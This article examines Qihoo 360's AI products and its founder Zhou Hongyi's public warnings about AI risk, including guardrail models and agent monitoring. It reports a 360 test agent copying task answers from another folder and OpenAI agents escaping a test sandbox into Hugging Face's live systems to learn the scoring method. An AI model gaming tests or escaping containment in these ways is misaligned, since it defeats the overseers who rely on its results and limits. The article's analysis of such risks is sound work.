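# Qihoo 360 as a security company in generative AI, and Zhou Hongyi's warnings about AI risk

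## The company, its founder and the meaning of "security" in its AI business

Qihoo 360 (360 from here on) is a Chinese internet security company based in Beijing. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded it in 2005, and its shares trade in Shanghai under the name 360 Security Technology. Chinese consumers know it for free antivirus software, a web browser and a search engine. Government bodies, banks and energy companies buy its defences against hackers. Since 2023 it has also sold generative AI, and it presents its security record as a reason to choose its models over those of larger rivals. In that time Zhou has publicly warned that AI systems invent facts, escape their users' control and may come to threaten human survival.

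### From free antivirus to AI agents

360 gave its antivirus program away and made its money from advertising. The program brought users to 360's browser, which led them to its search engine, where advertisers paid to reach them. At a security conference in Beijing in 2024, Zhou joked that advertising subsidises the company's security work and thanked users for looking at the ads, as Sun (2024) reported in *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*.

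Language models do not fit this arrangement well, because every answer uses paid computing power, whereas one more copy of an antivirus program costs almost nothing. According to Sun, Zhou gave this as the reason for charging consumers for AI, and 360 put its AI office tools into a membership at 216 yuan a year. By contrast, customers who bought 360's standard security products received its security large model, a language model for cyber-defence work, free. 360 did not offer the model separately, so it gave customers a reason to buy the company's other security products.

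360 also distributes other companies' models. Its 2024 AI Assistant let users choose among models from 15 Chinese providers. In October 2026, Zhou said in an interview published by the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, that 360 would not compete in building the largest general models. It had instead picked two fields, agent platforms and AI *anquan*. Agents are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and *anquan* means both security and safety. Zhou had a commercial reason for the move, as he had predicted a few months earlier, in TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出：AI落地最大的误区，是把先进发动机装在马车上*, that model makers would wipe out traditional security vendors.

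The company's main AI launches and announcements since 2023 are these:

- June 2023: 360 shows a new version of Zhinao (智脑, "360 brain"), its family of general-purpose models, with a digital double of Zhou, as Ma (2023) reported in *360 upped ante in AI large language model*.
- October 2023: Zhou presents a design for securing large models, in a speech that Sina Technology covered.
- March 2024: Zhou announces a plan to open-source a Zhinao model with 7 billion parameters; the 360Zhinao series is now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
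- July 2024: 360 makes its security large model free to buyers of its standard products, as China Daily (2024) reported.
- January 2025: Zhou promotes the Nami AI Search app by offering users 100 new-energy cars.
- March 2026: 360 releases "Security Lobster" (安全龙虾), named after the Chinese nickname for the agent program OpenClaw.
- 24 June 2026: 360 launches Tulongfeng, which searches software for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates network defence.
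- 28 July 2026: 360 launches Nami Work, an office platform for agents with security controls built in, described by 王 (2026), in *360闯入办公智能体赛道*.
- 1 December 2026: a Beijing industry conference names Tulongfeng as a model application of AI, according to 环球网's *360亮相AI+产业生态大会，图龙锋入选“人工智能+”应用案例* (2026).

360 has also moved closer to the Chinese state. The company, then listed in New York, agreed in December 2015 to a buyout worth about $9.3 billion and later listed in Shanghai. According to Sun's report, Zhou said the return was a way to replace foreign shareholders with domestic ones and bring the company into line with national interests. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, put 360 on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The Defense Department added it to a list of "Chinese military companies" in October 2022. 360 called the Commerce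 Department's accusations irresponsible and accused the department of politicising business. Zhou says Washington was punishing 360 for exposing state-backed hacking groups, 54 of them by his 2024 count. He told 钛媒体 that 360 had caught such groups on China's behalf.

### Zhou Hongyi's public roles

Zhou is one of China's first generation of internet entrepreneurs. In 1998 he founded 3721, which sold Chinese-language keywords that people could use instead of web addresses in Roman letters. Yahoo bought it in 2004, and Zhou ran Yahoo's China business before leaving to start 360.

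He also works at being a celebrity. Headlines collected in DoNews' *周鸿祎* cover his public quarrels and reconciliations with other executives, and the April 2024 sale of his used Maybach, which opened at 600 yuan and drew a bid of 9.9 million. In a September 2025 conversation about company bosses as influencers, he said an online following could pave the way for products, but warned that the attention can turn against the person receiving it.

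Zhou's third role is political, as a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the state but does not pass laws. Members put forward proposals at its annual session in March. In 2024 he planned to propose that the country regulate AI security, and he named dangers in the technology itself, its content and its ethics, according to a China Daily interview that 360 reposted in *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*. That November he became chair of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. 任 and 杨 (2024) noted in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* that he was the only entrepreneur to win such a chair.

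A warning from Zhou can therefore be policy advice, a news item and an advertisement at once. His sincerity is hard to judge from his words alone, and even a sincere warning may help sell the company's products.

### One Chinese word for security and safety

English separates security, which is protection from attackers, from safety, which is freedom from harm. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, objects to this in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same") (赵, 2026). Zhao borrows a test from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. One event can involve both, as when a network attack disables a train's brakes and the security failure leads to a safety accident. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan*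 for safety and using another word, *anbao* (安保), for security.

When 360 launched Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen in June 2026, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”* (2026) introduced them as two "AI安全" capabilities. A translator could correctly write "AI safety capabilities", but an English reader would then picture tools that stop AI systems from doing harm. Tulongfeng looks for flaws through which a hacker could enter, and Yitianzhen defends networks against intruders. Quartz (2026) avoided this confusion by writing "AI security tools", and TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) described the pair by their functions.

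Context does not always make clear whether *anquan* means security or safety. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference gave 360 an award for its work on AI *anquan* and agents. In *贡献AI安全治理中国方案，360获世界互联网大会杰出贡献奖*, 雷 (2026) called 360 the only "AI安全企业" among the winners, which can mean either an AI security company or an AI safety company. A month later the Beijing conference listed Tulongfeng, a tool for finding vulnerabilities, under "governance capability". So the distinction is blurred in Chinese as well as in translation.

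In Chinese regulation, *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety", also covers control of content. The word appears twice in the title of a draft national standard for generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, rendering *anquan* once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". CSET notes that the draft deals mainly with output the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power. In December 2024, 360 and other Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title has only *anquan*, while the English version has "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western readers took the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk, although Chinese standards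 put political content at the top of their list of dangers.

### Four problems under one word

Zhou and 360 use *anquan* for at least four problems, which differ in their causes and call for different remedies.

| Problem | How the harm arises | Example | Safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI software | An intruder exploits a vulnerability, tampers with a supplier's component or hides instructions in text that the model reads | Theft of trade secrets or user data | Security |
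| Harmful or false output | A model produces forbidden content or a hallucination, meaning fluent but false or unsupported text | An article with invented facts and figures | Safety, if no attacker caused it |
| Misuse by criminals | A person uses a working model as a tool | A deepfake video call that cost a company in Hong Kong HK$200 million | Mainly security, though the victims are outside the system |
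| Loss of control | An agent pursues its goal by means nobody wanted, and people can no longer direct, correct or stop it | An agent told to fix the climate comes to treat people as a variable | Safety |

Zhou draws these distinctions himself. In the October interview with 钛媒体, he separated misuse by bad actors from random error, and both from cases where an agent pursues its goal so intently that its moral training no longer restrains it. He described a mild case from 360's tests, in which an agent found the answers to its task in another folder and took them instead of doing the work.

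Zhou tends to blur the distinctions when he turns to remedies. At a forum in Tianjin in May 2025, he contrasted traditional threats, such as vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks, with AI's own weaknesses, such as hallucination. According to *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (古, 2025), he then offered 360's security large model as the answer to large models' *anquan* problems in general. 360 trained that model on two decades of security data and the experience of its security experts. This is a good reason to trust the model to deal with malicious code, but a much weaker reason to trust it to notice a false sentence or an agent that has begun to work around its instructions.

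### Two meanings of "AI against AI"

The slogan "AI against AI" has the same ambiguity. It can mean that AI defends networks against attackers who also use AI. Zhou argued for this in his 2024 interview with China Daily, saying that attackers can use models to write malicious software and build phishing sites, and that older defences cannot keep up. It can also mean that one model supervises another by checking its inputs and outputs, which 360 usually calls "using models to govern models" (以模治模).

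财经网's *从AI应用到AI安全攻防，360“AI+安全”创新成果亮相乌镇* (2026), publicity for 360's stand at Wuzhen in November 2026, describes the company as exploring both "AI countering AI" and "AI protecting AI". Under the heading of AI *anquan*, it then presents Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen, which are both network defence products.

Zhou's argument shifted from one meaning of "security" to the other in a March 2026 interview with 马, a reporter for the *Global Times*. He named three challenges: outdated defences, "hacker agents" that can attack without rest, and flaws in AI itself, including models whose values do not match human ones. He then recommended using models to govern models. His main example was an agent that searches programs day and night for vulnerabilities, backdoors and weak passwords, which helps with the first two challenges but does nothing about models with the wrong values.

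By September 2026, Zhou's idea of "using models to govern models" had broadened. 第一财经's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026) reports that he put it at the core of a new system of automated attack and defence, which was also meant to keep model output reliable and let people audit, interrupt and block agents.

There is a case for joining the two, because an agent that is out of control inside a company network may behave much like an intruder, and the same monitoring could catch both. But misleading answers, and agents' plans that go against their users' wishes, are harder to check for than software vulnerabilities. An engineer can test whether a reported vulnerability lets an attacker in, while these problems are often a matter of judgement, and the supervising model can be wrong in the same way as the model it supervises.

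### Disputes over 360's own software

This kind of supervision requires customers to give 360 deep access to their systems, so the company's past conduct with such access matters. Some accusations of misconduct failed in court. In 2010 Rising, a rival antivirus maker, accused 360 of installing a backdoor on users' computers. 360 replied that it had fixed a vulnerability, and it won the resulting lawsuit in 2011. In 2013 *National Business Daily* alleged that 360's software secretly removed competitors' products, and a court ordered the newspaper to apologise and pay 1.5 million yuan.

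Other episodes reflected less well on the company. In 2012 users found that 360's antivirus suite was offering a "high-risk vulnerability patch" that installed 360's own browser and had not been issued by Microsoft. 360 admitted that the patch was its own and said it was meant to help people upgrade from an outdated version of Internet Explorer. In 2017 360 shut down Waterdrop Live, which streamed video from cameras in schools, restaurants and other premises, after a blogger's complaint about privacy drew wide attention. 360 had responded that streaming was off unless the camera's owner turned it on, and Zhou had accused the blogger of taking part in a smear campaign, which the blogger denied.

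In 2015, in the dispute most relevant to AI, three antivirus testing organisations, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew that year's certifications from 360. They accused it of submitting a version that ran an engine from another company, Bitdefender, when the version on users' computers had that engine switched off. 360 denied cheating, called the testing standards outdated and withdrew from AV-Comparatives' tests. Test results matter in the same way to buyers of a guardrail, a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs, because a good score helps them only if they receive the version that was tested.

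### The question and the evidence

Zhou is suspicious of companies that warn about AI. In the October interview with 钛媒体, he described American developers as pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. He argued that some of their talk of danger was publicity and some was meant to bring in rules that would hold back latecomers, but that the danger was real. It is reasonable to be suspicious of 360 too, because it sells protection against much of what its founder warns about. Did his warnings change what the company researches, or only how it presents its products?

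Five kinds of evidence help answer the question. Zhou's statements show what he warned of and when. The dates matter because a product that came before a warning cannot be a response to it. The products show which of the four problems 360 charges customers to solve. Its published research is a better guide to what its engineers study than its slogans are, since a paper on loss of control is harder to produce. The behaviour of 360's deployed AI shows whether the company follows its own advice. Its spending and formal commitments show what it has given up for safety. The double meaning of *anquan* causes the most trouble here, because a budget line under that name may pay for antivirus engineers, content moderators or research on keeping agents under control.

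## What Zhou Hongyi has said about AI risk, 2019 to 2026

Zhou was warning about AI four years before 360 had a language model to sell. At the third World Intelligence Congress in May 2019, he asked who should take over an unmanned system when its sensors fail or an attacker compromises them. He noted that facial recognition inherits flaws from its training data. He also wanted specialist security firms, of which 360 is one, to attack even the most advanced AI systems before launch to find weaknesses before real attackers did. According to 21CTO's *Why AI Needs Human Ethics*, a short English summary of the speech, Zhou also said that technology must stay ahead of ethics and law. That doesn't fit well with his other points and may be a mistranslation.

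His warnings became much more frequent after ChatGPT made language models famous. The table lists 17 statements. In the last column, "yes" means 360 already offered at least part of the remedy, "planned" means it was working on one, and "partly" means the advice was general but favoured 360's line of business.

### The statements in order

| Date and occasion | Risk named | Remedy proposed | Did 360 sell it? |
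|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, World Intelligence Congress | Failed or hijacked sensors, flawed facial recognition | Attack testing by security firms before launch | Partly |
| February 2023, press remarks | Self-aware AI that threatens humanity; phishing | Automatic detection of AI-made attacks | Planned |
| March 2023, Weibo post | Conscious models, a "new species" | None; China should keep developing AI | No |
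| May 2023, 360 product launch | Hallucination, face-swapping | Checking answers with a search engine; marks that identify AI-made works | Yes |
| June 2023, Nishan Dialogue, Qufu | Uncontrolled use of models | AI as "co-pilot", with people central to decisions | Partly |
| July 2023, Global Digital Economy Conference, Beijing | Unreliable models, data leaks | A "cage" around models; private, specialised models | Partly |
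| August 2023, Internet Security Conference | Trick prompts, false medical findings | A small model that filters a large one | Planned |
| October 2023, national computer security conference | Three stages of risk, ending with human survival | Small supervising models, an agent framework | Yes, for the first stage |
| March 2024, annual political session | Deepfakes, political sabotage | National standards and security evaluations | No |
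| March 2025, annual political session | Hallucination, leaks, hijacked agents | Document look-up, security models, lenient regulation | Yes |
| May 2025, forum in Tianjin | Vulnerabilities, supply-chain attacks, hallucination | 360's security large model | Yes |
| March 2026, *Global Times* interview | Hacker agents, models with the wrong values | Models that govern models | Yes |
| July 2026, World AI Conference | Agents that act instead of only answering | General principles, beginning with *anquan* | No |
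| July 2026, comments on an OpenAI incident | Agents out of control in pursuit of a goal | A six-part plan, from advance controls to live monitoring | Yes |
| August 2026, comments on SpaceX | Agents that attack on their own | AI that restrains AI | Yes |
| September 2026, forum in Tianjin | Automated attacks, agents exceeding their permissions | Controls to audit, interrupt and block agents | Yes |
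| October 2026, 钛媒体 interview | Loss of control, which he calls certain | AI guards that watch and stop other agents | Yes |

360 already offered at least part of the remedy in nine of the 17 cases. Seven of those nine are among the eight most recent cases, and the other two date from before 2025. Press coverage explains some of this rise, because several of the 2026 articles describe 360's products alongside Zhou's comments. The company also had more products to sell by then.

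Zhou warned about attackers and criminals throughout the period. Hallucination was prominent in his warnings from May 2023 to May 2025 and less so afterwards, and deepfakes do not appear after March 2024. Threats to humanity appear three times in the entries for 2023 and not at all in those for 2024 and 2025. Loss of control became his main subject in the second half of 2026.

### From conscious machines to single-minded agents

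Zhou's first warnings about human survival depended on machines becoming conscious. In February 2023 he said that ChatGPT would probably become self-aware and threaten humanity within two to three years, as Shi (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*. He reasoned that a system with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would gain abilities its designers could not predict. That argument gives a reason to expect unpredicted abilities, but it does not explain why self-awareness would be one of them or why a self-aware machine would be hostile.

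A month later he repeated the prediction while telling people not to worry. The Future of Life Institute, which studies technological threats to humanity, had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Jiang reports in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI development* that Zhou replied on the social network Weibo on 30 March. He predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might evolve into a new species, and said nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring.

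Two state-run newspapers left out the prediction in their coverage the same day. Zhou dismisses the letter in both Liu (2023), *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks of AI*, and Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). He said that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, that it was too early to worry, and that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development. By "security" he seems to have meant national strength, since his reasons were productivity and competition between countries. Jiang left out the remark that it was too early to worry, so whether Zhou seemed alarmed or relaxed depended on which newspaper people read.

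Zhou's two positions are hard to reconcile. He estimated that China would need about two years to reach GPT-4's level and that AI would develop the threatening kind of self-awareness in two to three years. On that timeline, Chinese companies would catch up at about the time the danger began, which is a reason to prepare early.

In October 2023, Zhou divided AI risks into three stages at a national computer security conference. Short-term risks come from the model itself and include network security, data security and the content it generates. Medium-term risks come from people who misuse models, for example by faking faces and voices for fraud. The long-term risk is that much more powerful AI could threaten human survival. Zhou called the short-term risks the most urgent, and according to Sina, the products he described addressed those. He offered nothing specific for the long-term risk.

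By 2026 Zhou had dropped consciousness from his argument. That July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during an internal security test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhou disagreed with the many commentators who described this as an AI awakening and rebelling. According to *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), an article on the Sina portal (新浪网), he said that the agents had no self-awareness or malice and had got out of control while pursuing their goal, and that this made the threat more immediate. The evaluator METR investigated the incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn the test's scoring method, which is compatible with Zhou's account.

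Zhou gave his fullest version of the argument in the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体. He said that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and that users give agents goals because an agent is useless without one. In his account, when the goal is strong enough, the drive to finish the task outweighs any moral training the model has had. In a long task of ten steps, one step may go against human interests even though the agent treats it as justified. Zhou compared this with disaster films in which well-dressed people loot supermarkets within a week of the power failing. He concluded that a machine can turn against people without being conscious, and that loss of control is certain.

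He treated this certainty as separate from how much harm would follow. He said that an escaped mouse is merely lost, while an escaped tiger is dangerous. He thought today's systems would probably not cause a catastrophe, and that American companies had made some incidents sound more mysterious than they were. But he thought many of today's stories could become reality within two or three years if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

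Zhou's claim that loss of control is "certain" is easier to defend because he uses "loss of control" broadly. He applies it to a model that invents facts and to an agent that cheats on a test by finding the answer file. Such failures already happen, so it is safe to predict more of them. His case is much weaker for a far more serious failure, in which nobody can correct or stop an AI system. Rewards can push a model towards ruthless methods, but they don't make that outcome inevitable, because developers can change the rewards, limit what an agent is allowed to access, or decline to use it for some tasks.

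He also gave four reasons to think that AI now has great destructive power:

- Agents can operate the systems of companies, factories and cities, whereas a chatbot can only give bad answers.
- Models such as Anthropic's Mythos find software vulnerabilities faster and better than people do.
- Developers can pass hackers' experience to agents, and someone can then run a thousand copies of a fairly good hacker without rest.
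- AI that improves itself may change faster than people can understand it, much as a virus evolves around each new medicine.

Two of the four concern hacking, the field 360 knows best, and Zhou speaks about those with some authority. His comments on self-improvement relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, and he acknowledged that nobody yet had a mature method.

Zhou was more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He accused American companies of lowering the standard to an AI agent that roughly outperforms an ordinary person, and of treating self-improvement as if it must lead to AGI. He joked that a company would now be embarrassed to claim AGI unless one of its models had escaped control. But he considered it one-sided, though partly true, to call the danger an American trick to slow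 China down, a view he attributed to some people in China.

### Hallucination as a flaw and a feature

Zhou has changed his mind less about hallucination than about any other AI risk. In May 2023 he called it both the biggest weakness of large models and one of their characteristics, 环球网 reported. He said that a search engine copies knowledge, while a model tries to digest it and loses details. This does little harm in a story about the Monkey King fighting the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but he considered models unfit at that stage for law, education or medicine. In August he said that a model could cause a disaster by wrongly finding cancer in an MRI scan, 马 reported.

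In March 2025, Zhou extended the warning to government and business, telling Global Times that false output could mislead people who make policy, interpret laws or make business decisions (*'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications*). In the same interview, he defended hallucination, saying that "a model without hallucinations wouldn't be intelligent." He argued that the ability to make unexpected connections could help scientists imagine new drug molecules and protein structures.

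This defence does not distinguish making a guess from presenting one as fact. A chemist who receives a suggested new molecule knows it is a guess and can test it in a laboratory, but an official who receives an invented legal clause, written as fluently as a real one, may have no reason to check it. The harm comes from presenting the guess as fact, and a model could in principle offer guesses without doing so. Zhou's 2023 examples are consistent with this distinction, since they permit invention in fiction and forbid it in medicine, but his 2025 slogan is not.

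The remedy Zhou recommended, retrieval-augmented generation, also suited his company. In this method, a model looks up documents and uses them to correct its answer. It works better with a good search engine, and 360 owns one. In the May 2023 interview, Zhou admitted that Zhinao differed little from other models. He named two distinguishing features, its training data and its connection to search, and said that search would let it avoid hallucination. 360 could therefore claim an advantage on hallucination, the problem he ranked first. The remedy is still sensible, and any company with access to a search engine can use it.

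By October 2026, Zhou considered hallucination a lesser problem than the damage an agent could do, telling 钛媒体 that an article with made-up facts and data was tolerable by comparison. That ranking is fair when comparing a chatbot with a machine that controls a production line, but it is less reassuring for the officials and lawyers he had in mind a year and a half earlier.

### From caged models to working agents

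In the summer of 2023, Zhou wanted to keep models away from important systems. At a World Internet Conference event in Qufu that June, he said that a model should be a "co-pilot" and that human will should play the key role throughout a decision, 經濟通 reported. He added that AI should help employees do better and not lead to mass layoffs.

He made the point more sharply in Beijing on 2 July, when he said government bodies and companies should keep models "in a cage", separate from their existing operations, because models were still unreliable and would be hard to restrain once inside complicated applications. Shen rightly presented this as a call for caution in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be 'kept in a cage'*, but Zhou's keynote that day was about business opportunities. According to Gao (2023), in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real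 opportunity*, Zhou told the audience that public models lacked knowledge of particular industries, could leak company secrets, produced untrustworthy content and cost too much. He recommended small, specialised models that a customer trains on its own knowledge and runs on its own computers, so his call for caution also described a type of product.

In these statements, Zhou first presented agents as a means of control. In October 2023 he announced that 360 would launch an agent framework to make large models controllable, and said it would both give models new abilities and constrain them. The idea is reasonable, since software between a model and its tools can block forbidden actions. But the same software also lets the model act, which later became his main worry.

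In March 2025 he was still mainly concerned with attackers. Companies and government bodies were connecting agents to their computer systems, and a hacker who took over an agent could send harmful emails or halt a production line. By July 2026 he saw danger in agents that nobody had attacked. At the World AI Conference that month he said risks were growing as AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, according to Jiemian's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026). A week later, after the OpenAI incident, he said the security problems of agents were ten times as serious as those of models.

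He seems to have meant that figure as emphasis. 金融界's *周鸿祎：OpenAI智能体事件是AI安全关键分水岭* (2026) gives no method for it, and the site labels the article as AI-generated from third-party data. Zhou used the figure again in August, in 新浪网's *周鸿祎评马斯克把SpaceX装进AI* (2026), while commenting on reports that Musk was putting the whole of SpaceX "into AI". This time he cited more than 17,000 automated attacks by a model that OpenAI was testing. A count of attacks in one test does not show how agents compare with models in general.

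Zhou made his most concrete proposal in Tianjin on 2 September 2026. He said controls should cover an agent's whole life and people should be able to audit, interrupt and block it, 第一财经 reported. A buyer can test each of these, for example by comparing an agent's log with what it did or trying to stop it halfway through a task. According to NetEase's *周鸿祎：AI已改变网络攻防格局，需打造自动化攻防新体系* (2026), Zhou listed the main risks as automated vulnerability searches, attacks that exploit the results, and agents that exceed their permissions. In the same speech, he presented 360's tools and a plan to work with other companies on protecting infrastructure.

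In October he went further and said that only another group of AIs could fight an AI that was out of control. 360 would assign AI guards to the thousands of agents in a company to watch them, halt them and shut down the sealed environments they run in. But if a strong goal makes an agent ignore its moral training, as he argues, a guard with a strong goal may do the same. Zhou's partial answer, from 2023, was that a filter can be a small model with one narrow job and no knowledge of how to build a bomb. That answer suits a simple filter better than a guard that must understand what a capable agent is planning.

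His advice to customers has meanwhile moved away from confining AI. In the October interview he defined an "AI-native" business as one in which AI completes a full cycle of work without depending on people. He recommended that companies first train their staff to trust AI, then give them personal tools such as 360's Nami Work, without rushing to connect core production systems. After three to six months they could turn to agents that run whole workflows. The delay preserves some of his earlier caution. But in 2026 he described the goal as removing the human will he had put at the centre of decisions in 2023, even though he called loss of control certain in the same interview.

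Better models may justify part of this change, since much of what was unreliable in 2023 works well now. Zhou could also argue that monitoring, which 360 sells, has replaced the cage. The safety of his advice would then depend heavily on how good that monitoring is.

### Proposals as a political adviser

Zhou's policy proposals are narrower than his warnings. For the annual political session in March 2023, a few weeks after predicting a threat to humanity, he proposed open-source projects for large models and closer cooperation between technology companies and research institutes. Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* describes a plan for catching up with ChatGPT.

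His 2024 proposal was the most directly about risk. He wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models against them, so that people could not misuse or exploit them. He told China Daily that deepfakes could serve fraudsters and that AI could become a weapon against a country's political and national security systems. He told another news service that China should take the security of large models seriously early to avoid restrictions in future international competition.

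Such evaluations could bring work to security companies, but they could also burden 360, whose own large model, Zhinao, would have to pass them. Of all Zhou's proposals, this one looks least like a request for business, although much would depend on who wrote and ran the tests. He gained some influence over such questions that November as a chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee, whose work includes standards and international governance, as 任 and 杨 reported.

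In March 2025 Zhou told Global Times that regulators should tolerate certain errors by model developers and give them time to correct these errors instead of punishing them quickly, so that more firms could repeat the success of the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. In the same interview he asked for policies to support leading companies that offer "security plus AI" products, a description that fits 360 closely. He made similar requests in an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN about DeepSeek. According to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, he had suggested that the country use a security model to prevent AI risks. CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on cybersecurity industry* also quotes him as wanting policies for that industry.

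Zhou had just warned that false output could distort government policy and legal interpretation, and a grace period leaves the people who rely on the models to bear the harm from such errors. There is still a case for leniency, since no developer can remove hallucination completely and fining companies for every false sentence would keep useful models off the market. He could have asked for strict rules in policy and law and tolerance elsewhere, in line with the distinction he drew in 2023.

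None of these proposals would limit how capable a model may become or require a developer to delay a release. This fits his reply to the pause letter, but it means his most serious warning has no matching policy proposal.

### Are the warnings sales talk?

Zhou has a clear conflict of interest, and his emphasis has shifted with 360's products. He stressed hallucination when Zhinao's link to search was a selling point, and agents when 360 had begun to sell both agents and tools to control them. In a podcast with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, he said that "in the end a company has to sell products and promote itself." He was explaining his use of short videos, according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on business model*, and did not mention AI risk, so the remark is not an admission that his warnings are meant to sell products, though it does describe how he sees public speech by a company's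 founder.

A July 2026 article on 新浪网 about the OpenAI incident turns Zhou's warning into an advertisement for 360. It begins with his explanation of what went wrong, then cites unnamed industry analysts. They argue that only companies skilled in both models and security can lead, because model developers cannot foresee an agent's hidden misbehaviour and traditional security firms do not understand models well enough. The next paragraph introduces 360 as a company with both skills and describes two network-security products, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. These could have helped Hugging Face resist the intrusion, but they would not have changed the agents' goals.

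A defender of Zhou can answer that a security company would be among the first to notice such dangers and would build products against them, just as doctors earn money from the illnesses they diagnose. 360 has spent two decades studying attackers, so it had good reason to expect that criminals would use ChatGPT to write phishing emails. Zhou warned of this in February 2023, while 360 was still studying how to detect such attacks. This defence works well for attacks and misuse, because the warning came before the product and drew on the company's experience.

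Experience with malicious code is of little help with hallucination and loss of control. 360 also builds models and tests agents, and Zhou's story of the agent that looked up the answers came from those tests. But many other developers have similar experience, so his view on these risks deserves no more weight than theirs.

Some of his statements are hard to explain as marketing. In March 2023 he predicted conscious machines and admitted that nobody knew what to do about them, which gave 360 nothing to sell, though it perhaps helped his own reputation as a thinker. His proposal for national evaluations could have cost 360 money. After the OpenAI incident he rejected the most frightening explanation. A cynic would reply that no vendor can help against a conscious, rebellious machine, whereas 360 can charge for dealing with an agent that exceeds its permissions. But even if Zhou's explanation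 suited 360, METR's finding suggests that it was also the more accurate one.

Zhou's interests probably influence which remedies he proposes more than which dangers he describes. The dangers are mostly real, and some have already occurred. His remedies rarely require 360 to give anything up. In these statements he does not propose that outsiders test 360's own agents before release, although in 2019 he wanted security firms to test other companies' systems in this way. Nor does he suggest that 360 hold back a product until the company can control it. Such proposals would have been good evidence against the charge that his warnings are sales talk, because they would have gone against his own interests.

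Zhou's speeches show that he knew about the risks of hallucination by May 2023 and had considered agents acting against their users' interests by October 2026, so he cannot later claim otherwise. They do not show how many engineers work on either problem. Zhou often speaks about what is in the news, and reporters choose the most striking parts, as they did with his reply to the pause letter. A subject may therefore fill his interviews while few people at the company work on it, or rarely come up while many do.

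Some of his claims, however, can be checked against other evidence. In May 2023 he said that 360 had set up an internal AI *anquan* team. If the team worked on more than network defence, it should have left papers, evaluations or named staff. In the introduction to its interview, 钛媒体 credits 360 with four years of work on "using models to govern models" and "AI against AI", which would put the start in 2022. But in August 2023 马 described the small filtering model as an idea that 360 had recently put forward. The four years may include 360's work on AI for network defence, which "AI against AI" also covers.

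## Models that supervise other models: 360's guardrail products

In August 2023 Zhou suggested putting a small filtering model in front of a large one. Two months later he had a full design for securing language models. 360 has kept the design's main ideas since then, though it has renamed the products several times. The products are meant to address risks that arise inside a model rather than those from hackers on the network.

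### Four principles from October 2023

According to Sina, Zhou started from the view that a specialised model inherits the safety problems of the general model it is built on. A hospital or bank that adapts a general model for its own work therefore takes on flaws it did not create and may not be able to detect. Zhou proposed that a model should be safe (安全), good (向善), credible (可信) and controllable (可控), and paired each principle with a technique.

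"Safe" is *anquan* again, and here it means security, the protection of the network and data around the model. Models run on ordinary software, which has flaws. 360 later used its security large model to help audit open-source projects and found nearly 40 vulnerabilities, in programs including llama.cpp, which runs models on everyday computers, and Dify, which people use to build applications on top of models. An intruder who takes over the program running a model does not need to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The data also need protection from ordinary users. In March 2025 Zhou warned in Global Times that an assistant given an organisation's confidential documents could reveal them to people not authorised to read them.

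The principle of "good" concerns what the model writes. 360 uses a small specialised model to both train and monitor the large one. For monitoring, the small model checks each question and answer as it passes. For training, a common technique is to have the small model score the large model's practice answers, so that the large model learns to write answers that score well. If one small model does both jobs, the large model may learn to produce bad answers that the small one mistakenly scores well, and the small model will then miss those same answers during monitoring. A developer can reduce this risk by training with one model and monitoring with another.

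To make a model credible, 360 connects it to search so that it can check its answers against documents. To make it controllable, 360 planned to rely on its agent framework, which might, for example, let a bank's agent read an account but not move money out of it, whatever the model outputs. Such a limit is the sturdiest of the four techniques because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model's reasoning.

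360 planned to sell all this to other companies as a "large model security butler", which would combine network and data security, a content guardrail, search and a visual display for monitoring data.

### One request, step by step

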